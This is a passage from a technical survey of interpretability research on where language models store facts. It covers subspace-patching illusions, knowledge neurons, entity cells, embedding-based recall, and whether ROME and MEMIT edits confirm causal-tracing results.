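Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, beat the other types of SAE on this test at the usual levels of sparsity, although they were slightly worse at reconstructing the original vector. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained MDAS and a mask together, which scored 0.87. This is much higher than the 60.1% on Llama 2, but it comes from a different model, fewer attributes and only the entities and templates on which that model did best. It is also an average over cities and Nobel laureates, so country and language could still be hard to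 separate.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a flaw in SAE training, called feature absorption, that may explain some of the difficulty with places. The sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one attribute implies another, as a country implies its continent. If an SAE has one feature for India and one for Asia, both are active for Mumbai, and both add to the penalty. The SAE can reduce the penalty by learning "India" and "Asia except India" instead. Copying the Asia feature would then miss the continent of Indian cities, and copying the India feature would change the country and continent together. SAEs also tended to do better on RAVEL when they had more than 400 features active at once, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature.

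### When the patch creates the effect

A subspace patch may pass the test without finding anything the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small network as an example. The network turns a number x into a hidden vector h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x because the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first coordinate changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

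Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

Patching a combination of the first and second coordinates makes the network give the source's answer, although the patch doesn't change the coordinate that carries the signal. Patching either coordinate alone leaves the output at 1. The combination works because the first coordinate differs between the inputs, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the second.

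Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on prompts in which John and Mary go somewhere together and the model has to name the person John gives something to. They used DAS to find a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP that encoded the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

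Factual recall gave similar results. DAS found single directions in MLP activations that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction. Patching the whole MLP barely changed the two answers' scores.

RAVEL patches the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to this illusion. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect its output. They found no subspace of the stream at their chosen layer that was disconnected from all later components. The stream is also a bottleneck at its position, because information from earlier components can't bypass it. Patching along a direction that DAS found in the stream after the same layer reduced the preference for the right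 name by 140.7%. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that didn't affect the relevant attention heads, so the effect didn't depend on a disconnected part.

#### Whether this is an illusion at all

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. The test could then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. The reply also attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

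The small network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can make the suspect direction the one that carries the signal, while the other two become disconnected and dormant. The network's behavior gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. But the argument is weaker for a real MLP, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

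Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects and sentence templates held out of training, so simple overfitting can't account for the second objection. They did find overfitting when the training data contained few names, which is a reason for caution about the 40 cities in GPT-2 small.

#### A part with more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a related problem that does affect the residual stream. They trained single DAS directions on 90 tasks, some from RAVEL, in 14 models. They measured how much each patch raised the source's answer relative to the base's and compared this with the effect of patching the whole vector at the same site.

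The two patches are easiest to compare at the last position after the last layer, where replacing the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Patching along a direction trained with the usual cross-entropy loss typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. On the task of finding a city's language with Llama-3.2-3B, it had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector on all 100 test pairs.

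Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole vector when the rest of the vector has the opposite effect. Suppose that changing the city moves the stream by (1, 0) and that later layers read along (1, 1). Patching the whole vector has an effect of 1. The unit vector halfway between these two directions is about (0.924, 0.383), and patching along it moves the stream by (0.854, 0.354), for an effect of 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1. The extra effect comes from moving the stream by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which changing the city does not do.

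Training DAS with cross-entropy favors such directions because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target, so the choice of loss caused most of the excess.

In six smaller models, patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of prompt could reach. This excess was less common on RAVEL than on the grammar tasks, but still frequent. At 4,300 of the sites, DAS changed the answer although patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another position. Most of these effects were small, but a map drawn from them would show the fact at sites that the model doesn't use for it. Much of the excess arose because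 the patch made later positions attend more to the patched one. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess.

RAVEL and MIB count right answers, so they don't measure how far a patch overshoots once the answer has changed. Training for isolation doesn't solve this, because MDAS could in principle find a direction that pushes the model towards "Japan" only when the question is about countries. That direction would score well on both parts of the test without being the one the model normally uses.

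### What survives for linear subspaces

Replacing linear subspaces with curved or otherwise flexible maps makes the problem much worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that the approach becomes vacuous without limits on the map between a model's vectors and the variables a researcher wants to find. As with flexible probes, a sufficiently powerful map could look up France by itself and put it in a separate slot.

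A linear subspace can't do this as freely, but it still has many parameters to fit. Specifying 164 directions in Llama 2 takes about 670,000 numbers, and RAVEL has fewer than 1,800 cities to train on. Success on the training cities would therefore be weak evidence without tests on unfamiliar cities. The best evidence for separate attributes is that MDAS subspaces in the middle layers of Llama 2 work on unfamiliar cities and preserve most of the other attributes. Several methods also have difficulty with the same pairs of attributes, which suggests a property of the model, though the difficulty could come from relations between the attributes themselves.

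The size of an effect is much weaker evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole vector next to that of any learned subspace, and repeating the patch with attention held fixed. This would catch Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in GPT-2 small, which had a large effect while the whole MLP had almost none. But it would miss the one in their three-coordinate network, where the misleading direction and the whole vector both give exactly 5.

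Detecting that case requires evidence about how the model reads and writes the direction. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence for the order of the names. Their direction in the residual stream had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the later attention heads were most sensitive to, and they identified earlier heads that wrote to it. The equivalent for a city's country would be to find which MLPs at the city's last token write into the subspace, and which attention heads read from it when the question is about countries but not when it is about languages.

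## Where facts sit in the weights

Finding a fact in the weights means finding which weights computed the vectors that probes, patches and lenses examine. The MLPs are the obvious place to start, since they hold nearly two thirds of GPT-2 XL's weights. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the early MLPs, they lost most of the associations they had been able to read at the subject.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

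Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read an MLP as a memory. A simple MLP with n neurons turns a stream vector x into

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x + b₁)v₁ + f(k₂·x + b₂)v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x + bₙ)vₙ

Here kⱼ, the key of neuron j, holds its input weights, and vⱼ, its value, holds its output weights. The term bⱼ is an offset, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. An MLP compares the query with every key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well each key matched, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns only the value whose key matches the query.

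Suppose that attention has gathered the name at "le", so that x contains one unit of a "Space" direction and one unit of a perpendicular "Needle" direction. A neuron whose key is the sum of these directions, with an offset of −1, has an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For "Space Shuttle", its activation is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The neuron therefore detects the two words together, and if its value points along a direction for Seattle, this one neuron stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

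Giving every fact its own neuron would waste most of the model's capacity. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. An MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL has 3,200 weights, enough for 6,400 bits at that rate. Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits, so each neuron's share of the capacity is several hundred facts. A model that stores facts this densely has to use each neuron for many facts, and probably spreads each fact over many neurons.

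An MLP can, in principle, store facts this densely. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed-form recipe for building an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts, with no training, so we know exactly how it holds each fact. The paper also uses this construction to explain why language models can store facts at the best rate that information theory allows. Training may find a different solution, however.

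### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. For each neuron, they estimated how much the probability of the right answer changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. They repeated this for several paraphrases of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, to discard neurons that respond to a particular wording. Suppressing the remaining "knowledge neurons" made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

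Keeping only the neurons that paraphrases share assumes that a fact uses the same neurons however the query is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?* and found that it fails for many facts, whose neurons change with the wording. They propose that these neurons are tied more to the query than to the fact, and that attention helps select which ones the model uses.

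In a model that reads from left to right, the words after "The Space Needle" cannot change which neurons activate at "le", the last token of the name. They can change only which neurons activate at later positions and how much each neuron at "le" affects the answer. A set of neurons that changes with the wording may therefore include many that process the question, even if the stored link from the building to Seattle stays the same.

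The components involved in recall also change during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, traced them in OLMo-7B at 40 points in its training and in the finished model. MLP layers kept their roles more steadily than attention heads did. The heads that specialised in single answers changed most. Those at the last of the 40 points overlapped by only 0.2 with those in the finished model (1 would mean identical sets), though that point came less than a third of the way through training. The comparison treats each MLP layer as a single component, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons kept the same facts.

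### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to follow a lookup from neuron to neuron. It studies how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model usually has to combine the two names before it can look up the sport.

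They began by cutting the model down to the parts that matter. Google DeepMind's post on the circuit divides the process into three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the tokens of the name at its last token.
2. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turn them into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Later attention heads, above all one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

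When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier derived from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. After further simplifications, including removing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards, the circuit still got 85% right by layer 6, compared with about a third for guessing. This left five MLPs with about 51,000 neurons in total and a known input and output, which made it a very favourable case for neuron-level analysis.

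#### Neurons that combine the names directly

In a post, Google DeepMind tests two explanations of how these MLPs work. In the simpler one, each neuron detects combinations of names, like the Space Needle neuron above, and writes all the model's stored facts about the athlete. Each neuron does this for several athletes, which saves space. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so the right facts add up while the errors mostly cancel.

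Cutting the connections between the five layers did substantial damage, especially cutting those from layer 2. This is evidence against this account, which implies that the layers could work in parallel.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model got right, replaced each neuron's activation, one at a time, with its average over all the athletes, and recorded how the probability of each right answer changed. A neuron's effect on one fact was generally only weakly correlated with its effect on another. The one pair with a moderate correlation was the year of Jordan's NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

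Finally, the neurons that pass the sport to the layer 16 head should be the ones that combine the names. The team measured this with a quantity they call the non-linear excess:

excess = A(Michael Jordan) − A(Michael, other surname) − A(other first name, Jordan) + A(neither name)

A is the average activation for each group of names. If a neuron adds a contribution from each name, the excess is zero. If it activates at 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise, the excess is 1. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the excess that reached the head arose in the neurons connected directly to it, so earlier neurons must have done much of the combining.

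#### Scrambling the names first

The other explanation starts from a problem with adding names together. For two-token names, the input to the five MLPs is approximately a sum of one vector per name, and any linear function g of such a sum satisfies

g(Michael Jordan) + g(Tim Duncan) = g(Michael Duncan) + g(Tim Jordan)

A neuron that responds to both real basketball players must therefore also respond to at least one of the invented ones. The model could avoid this if its early MLPs scrambled each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the others. Later MLPs could then look up the scrambled names. The team calls this "hash and lookup".

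A probe for the sport was about 50% accurate before the five MLPs, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from there, with a bigger step at layer 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, the probe should have failed until the lookup began. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do.

Some evidence also supported the explanation. The team measured how far each MLP's outputs departed from the additive pattern in the equation, on a scale from 0% (fully additive) to 100% (no additive pattern left). Most MLPs scored 60 to 70%, compared with only 20 to 40% for MLPs with randomly shuffled weights. The real MLPs evidently learned to break the pattern, so a weaker version of the explanation may be right, but the team found it very hard to test.

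#### A baseball neuron

Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, one neuron in layer 5 was more active for the baseball player 89% of the time. Fixing this neuron's activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

The neuron partly amplified a baseball signal that earlier layers had already written, but it could still pick out baseball players reasonably well without that input. It also responded to text with no obvious link to baseball, such as "External" in "External links". The fact that a particular person plays baseball depends on the neuron's many input weights and on the earlier neurons that process the name, so even this neuron doesn't hold that fact.

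#### Why the attempt stalled

Nanda and colleagues think they failed to explain the lookup because memorised facts have so little structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has no general rule to learn. The only meaningful things to find between input and output may be the names and an increasingly accurate version of the sport. The researchers also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret, even though they knew all of the training data.

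They recommend treating the early MLPs as a "multi-token embedding", a table that turns a whole name into a vector, and studying how later layers use that vector. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative, but still considered the circuit analysis one of the more trustworthy studies of factual recall.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. Nanda and colleagues tested two specific explanations and acknowledged that many others are possible. A lack of structure among the facts also doesn't rule out a simple way of storing them, such as one neuron per person. The researchers considered that scheme interpretable but too inefficient for a model to use.

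### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) reported something close to one neuron per person in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or thing, using 200 popular entities, including 82 places and 48 people. Their prompts kept the entity the same and varied the attribute, as in "The location of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact.

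For each neuron, they recorded the activation at the entity's last token and expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The stability score is

S = (average of z)² ÷ (standard deviation of z)

where both statistics are taken over the prompts about the entity. If a neuron has z values of 9 and 11, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so S = 100. Values of 2 and 18 have the same average, but their standard deviation is 8, so S = 12.5. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

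In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of these candidates were in layers 0 to 5. The neuron for Paris was number 231 in layer 1, and the one for Tokyo was number 188 in the same layer.

The score is less reliable with few prompts, and Yona and colleagues used only two per entity. A neuron with z values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 906, far more than the strongly active neuron with values of 9 and 11. Some coincidences like this are likely among roughly half a million neurons, so a high score needs supporting evidence from an intervention.

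#### Suppressing a cell and switching it on

The researchers suppressed a cell by multiplying its activation by a number that they lowered from 1 to −3. Suppressing Barack Obama's cell reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

However, multiplying by −3 makes the neuron write the opposite vector at three times the strength, rather than just removing the cell's contribution. This could push the residual stream away from Obama even if other neurons had already identified him. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cell's direction is specific to its entity, but weaker evidence that recall depends on the cell.

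They also tried activating a cell without naming its entity. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced the vector at "X" with an average over entities, then set one cell to a value based on its activation for Obama. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted an answer as right if its first token was among the model's top five. Setting the correct entity's cell recovered 63.3% of the answers. Using the average vector alone recovered 1.8%, as did setting a different entity's cell.

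This is a striking result for one neuron, but the researchers acknowledge that the figure is optimistic because they chose the strength of the change separately for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from its average. At the upper end, the neuron is far outside its normal behavior.

The cell probably supplies the identity of the entity. Setting one value in an early layer recovered answers to different questions, which suggests that later layers retrieved the facts. In that case, neuron 231 indicates that the text is about Paris, while the link from Paris to France is stored elsewhere. Yona and colleagues likewise describe the cells as access points to facts.

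#### Names or things

A neuron might respond to a word instead of the thing it refers to. "Paris" written in several scripts led to the same neuron, as did "FBI" and its full name, which suggests a response to the thing itself. But the published list also gives the same neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, even though Troy is a city and Helen is a person. New York and New York City, however, have different neurons despite their overlapping names. These neurons seem to track something between a word and an entity.

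The findings also fit poorly with those from Pythia, where different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. If a single neuron gave access to everything about him, its effects should have stood out for all nine facts. Jordan is famous, so obscurity can't explain the difference. But the models differ, and replacing a neuron's activation with its average is a much gentler change than reversing it.

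Results from other models suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, recovered by switching on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The last column applies a common criterion based on the probability of the answer and allows up to five neurons per entity. OLMo's success rate in that column is slightly higher than Qwen's, but far fewer of its cells qualified, and suppressing them also affected the control entity. In the models outside the Qwen family, the candidates were generally deeper and more spread out. Training a Qwen model to follow instructions left 190 of the 200 cells the same.

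### Neurons as parts of a circuit

Entity cells are one recent case for treating neurons as meaningful units. Many researchers had stopped doing so because of superposition and used sparse autoencoders to find directions instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make another case in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, a vector in the stream's coordinates, instead of the neurons' own activations, which have a privileged basis.

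They tested this on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. Using activations instead of outputs made the necessary circuit about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

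Grammar is not factual recall, but Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons with a large enough effect on the output. From these they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

- the idea of a capital
- the idea of a state
- Dallas
- Texas
- saying a capital
- saying "Austin"

These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with learned features. Strengthening, weakening or reversing the neurons changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states.

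Changing a single neuron in layer 23 could make the model give the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. This neuron helps relate many states to their capitals, so it is not where the fact about Austin is stored. The two neurons in the Dallas group are not specific to Dallas either. According to automatic descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The groups are also cleaner than the circuit as a whole, because the researchers chose 23 neurons by hand and left 234 unexplained.

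Even if most neurons each represented one clear concept, facts might still be hard to find. A neuron can represent "baseball" or "places in Texas" while the information about which names should activate it is spread over thousands of weights. Interpretable neurons would make it easier to follow what the model does with a fact, but the mapping from names to facts could still be as hard to interpret as it was in Pythia.

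### Attributes already in the embedding

In the key-value account, the subject's vector identifies the subject, and an MLP looks up its attributes. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a different arrangement, in which the subject's embedding already contains all its attributes and the MLP only selects the one being asked for. In this arrangement, the facts are stored in the embedding matrix.

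The theory concerns N subjects, R relations and random facts, where each relation pairs every subject with a different answer from a shared set of N. The main theorem states that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with

d = 6R log₂N + 1

coordinates in its stream and an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N.

For 1,000 subjects and 4 relations, log₂N is about 9.97, so each attribute needs a code of about 60 numbers. The four codes take 240 coordinates, and the relation takes one more, for a total of 241. A lookup table with one neuron for each pair of subject and relation would need 4,000 neurons, or 8,000 for 2,000 subjects. In the theorem's construction, doubling the number of subjects adds only about 24 coordinates.

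#### How the selection works

Each possible answer gets a code made of 60 numbers, all 1 or −1. The dot product of a code with itself is 60, and the proof shows that one can choose 1,000 codes so that no two have a dot product above about 45. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

A subject's embedding is the codes for its four attributes, followed by a 0. The embedding for relation j is 240 zeros followed by the number j. Attention adds the two, so the vector at the last position contains all four answers and the relation's number.

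The MLP then computes a penalty for each block of 60 coordinates, p = 2|j − ℓ|, where ℓ is the number of the block. The penalty is 0 for the block that the question asks about and at least 2 for the others. Each coordinate c in the block becomes

max(0, c − p) − max(0, −c − p)

With p = 0, this gives back c. With p = 2 or more, both terms are zero, because c is always 1 or −1. In a smaller example with two relations and codes of length two, Paris has the country code (1, −1) and the language code (−1, −1). When the question is about the country, the MLP leaves the first block as (1, −1) and turns the second into (0, 0). Adding the blocks gives the code for France. The MLP contains no information about Paris and would work just as well for any other city.

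This arrangement doesn't reduce total storage. The embeddings for 1,000 subjects contain 241,000 numbers, and that count grows in proportion to N × R × log N, as does the parameter count of an efficient lookup MLP. The facts have moved from weights the model uses in every computation to a table it reads one row at a time.

#### New facts for an old MLP

Training may not produce the theorem's construction, so the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models learned all the facts with 128 coordinates, although the theorem's formula gives 1,153. The theorem therefore guarantees that a model of a given size is large enough, but a smaller one may also work. When the researchers fixed the subjects' embeddings at random values and trained only the rest of the model, it needed 512 coordinates.

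They then tested whether the trained MLP had memorised any facts:

1. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that reads the attribute from a subject's embedding.
2. They made up an entirely new set of random facts.
3. They used the linear maps to compute embeddings that would encode the new facts in the same format.
4. They put these embeddings into the model, changed nothing else, and asked it about the new facts.

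The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training. An MLP that worked as a lookup table for the old facts should have performed at chance. In models trained with fixed random embeddings, the same procedure gave results near chance, as expected if those models had stored their facts in the other weights.

Mistakes in models that were too small are also consistent with this. With 48 coordinates and 16 relations, the model answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave a true attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected if errors were random. In a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind.

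#### Questions with several steps

Keeping attributes in the embedding takes much more space when questions have several steps. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" by selection alone, the embedding of x has to contain the answer to every two-step question about x. With 4 relations, that means 16 answers for two steps and 64 for three. The paper proves that a model answering directly needs either much larger embeddings or many more weights in its layers to handle extra steps. Writing out the intermediate answers avoids this, because the model can then fetch a new embedding after each step. A model that answers two-step questions without writing out the intermediate answer would therefore benefit from keeping some lookup in its layers, even if its embeddings hold many single facts.

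#### How far this reaches pretrained models

In the experiments, each subject was a single token with its own embedding. "Space Needle" spans several tokens, so a pretrained model has to assemble an equivalent vector from them. The paper suggests that the structure might emerge at intermediate layers. If so, something in the earlier layers must still connect the building to Seattle, and how the model looks up that fact remains unexplained. The two accounts could then describe successive stages, with early MLPs writing a subject's attributes into its vector and later components selecting among them. This is close to the "multi-token embedding" that Nanda and colleagues proposed for Pythia.

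In probes of five pretrained models, the mean reciprocal rank for facts about people averaged 0.44 at the token embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layer ranged from 30% of the way through the model to the last layer. A model that kept all its facts in the embedding matrix should not need so many layers to make them readable. Some of the score at the embeddings may also reflect easy guesses, since the relations include gender and religion, which have few possible answers. The embedding of a one-token city name, such as Paris, could hold more of the answer, but the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues did badly there.

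Attention may also perform the selection in a pretrained model. The theorem has a version without an MLP that uses one attention head per relation. Each head attends to the subject only when the question concerns its relation. Chughtai and colleagues found few such heads in Pythia-2.8b.

The researchers acknowledge that they have causal evidence only for the small models. Their test with new facts has no direct counterpart in pretrained models. Hernandez and colleagues' edits to city vectors in GPT-J come fairly close, but they may have replaced the city itself instead of only its country. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to change Paris's country while leaving its other attributes alone, then check that the later MLPs are not needed to produce the new answer.

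## Whether a fact has a single location

To correct a wrong fact by changing a few weights, a developer has to choose which ones. Many editing methods assume that the fact is stored in one place, such as the MLP of one middle layer, and that an edit will work best there.

### Editing one layer

Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL, then used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether those MLPs store the facts. ROME changes a fact by altering one matrix, W, in one MLP. W turns the activations of the MLP's neurons into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the whole pattern of activations as a key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under it, whereas in the per-neuron view each neuron has its own key. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain in *Factual Association* that a matrix can return every value exactly if the keys are perpendicular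 unit vectors, and can hold more keys if some error is acceptable.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the name after various short random texts and average the neurons' activations at "le". This gives k\*, the key for the Space Needle.
2. Use gradient descent to find a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at "le". A second term in the loss discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
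3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

The third step has an exact solution. For any key k, the edited matrix W′ gives

W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × (q·k) ÷ (q·k\*), where q = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text, and its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share. For the Space Needle's own key the fraction is 1, so the output becomes v\*. If another building's key gives a fraction of 0.1, its output receives a tenth of the same change.

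Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

They also tried the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over best to paraphrases at layer 18, near layer 15, where the tracing effect had peaked. They took this agreement as confirmation that the traced MLPs store the facts.

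In the same paper, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, which is a reason to doubt that inference. If they are right, an edit at layer 17 should succeed whichever layer held the original fact, so its success is not evidence that layer 17 held it. Gradient descent also optimizes the vector only to produce "Paris", and the resulting vector may outweigh what other layers contribute toward "Seattle".

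ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing the location a model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when the prompt names Seattle and asks for the city's iconic landmark, and changing both answers takes two edits. So even if each association had a single location, what people would call one fact may have two locations.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and divides each edit among several MLPs. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, the range that tracing identified. MEMIT first finds the change to the subject's vector after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits the MLPs in order, so that layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8.

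After 10,000 edits, GPT-J's accuracy was 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as the 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy on the edited questions was only 21.0%.

MEMIT, which divides each edit equally among six layers of GPT-J, fits the tracing results better than a single-layer edit does, since restoring a group of MLPs has a larger effect than restoring one. But the researchers chose equal shares because earlier work had found that edits are more robust when the changes to the weights are small. MEMIT's success therefore doesn't show that GPT-J originally divided its facts among those layers, equally or otherwise.

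### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues reported that tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if a fact that traces to layer 5 is no easier to edit there than any other fact.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two for 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. They measured the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time, and separately edited each fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

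rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99.

If tracing finds where facts are stored, edits at layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

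The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits at the last layer fail. Those edits are almost bound to fail, since no attention remains after that MLP to carry information from the subject to the answer. Because nearly all other edits succeed, there is also little variation left for tracing to predict.

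But this ceiling can't explain the whole result. On paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, yet tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and four more editing tasks, some of which resemble tracing more closely. The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score explained by the edited layer alone, then by the layer and the tracing effect together.

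| Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7, 94.8 | 77.5, 77.7 |
| Produce the answer that the model gave with a noisy subject | 29.4, 31.0 | 75.1, 75.2 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7, 85.8 | 69.8, 70.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0, 88.0 | 42.4, 43.6 |
| Produce the true answer despite a noisy subject | 42.2, 42.5 | 63.4, 66.6 |

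The largest gain from tracing in any combination was 3.2 points, on the last task, which has the same noisy input and target as tracing. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

For 74 of the facts, the strong tracing effects were confined to a few layers of GPT-J, yet tracing was no more useful for predicting edits to those facts than for the others. This suggests that tracing's poor predictions are not simply due to GPT-J spreading each fact across every layer.

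### Why the two disagree

Hase and colleagues reply that tracing and editing test different things. This distinction doesn't undermine the tracing maps, but it means ROME's success can no longer count as independent evidence for them.

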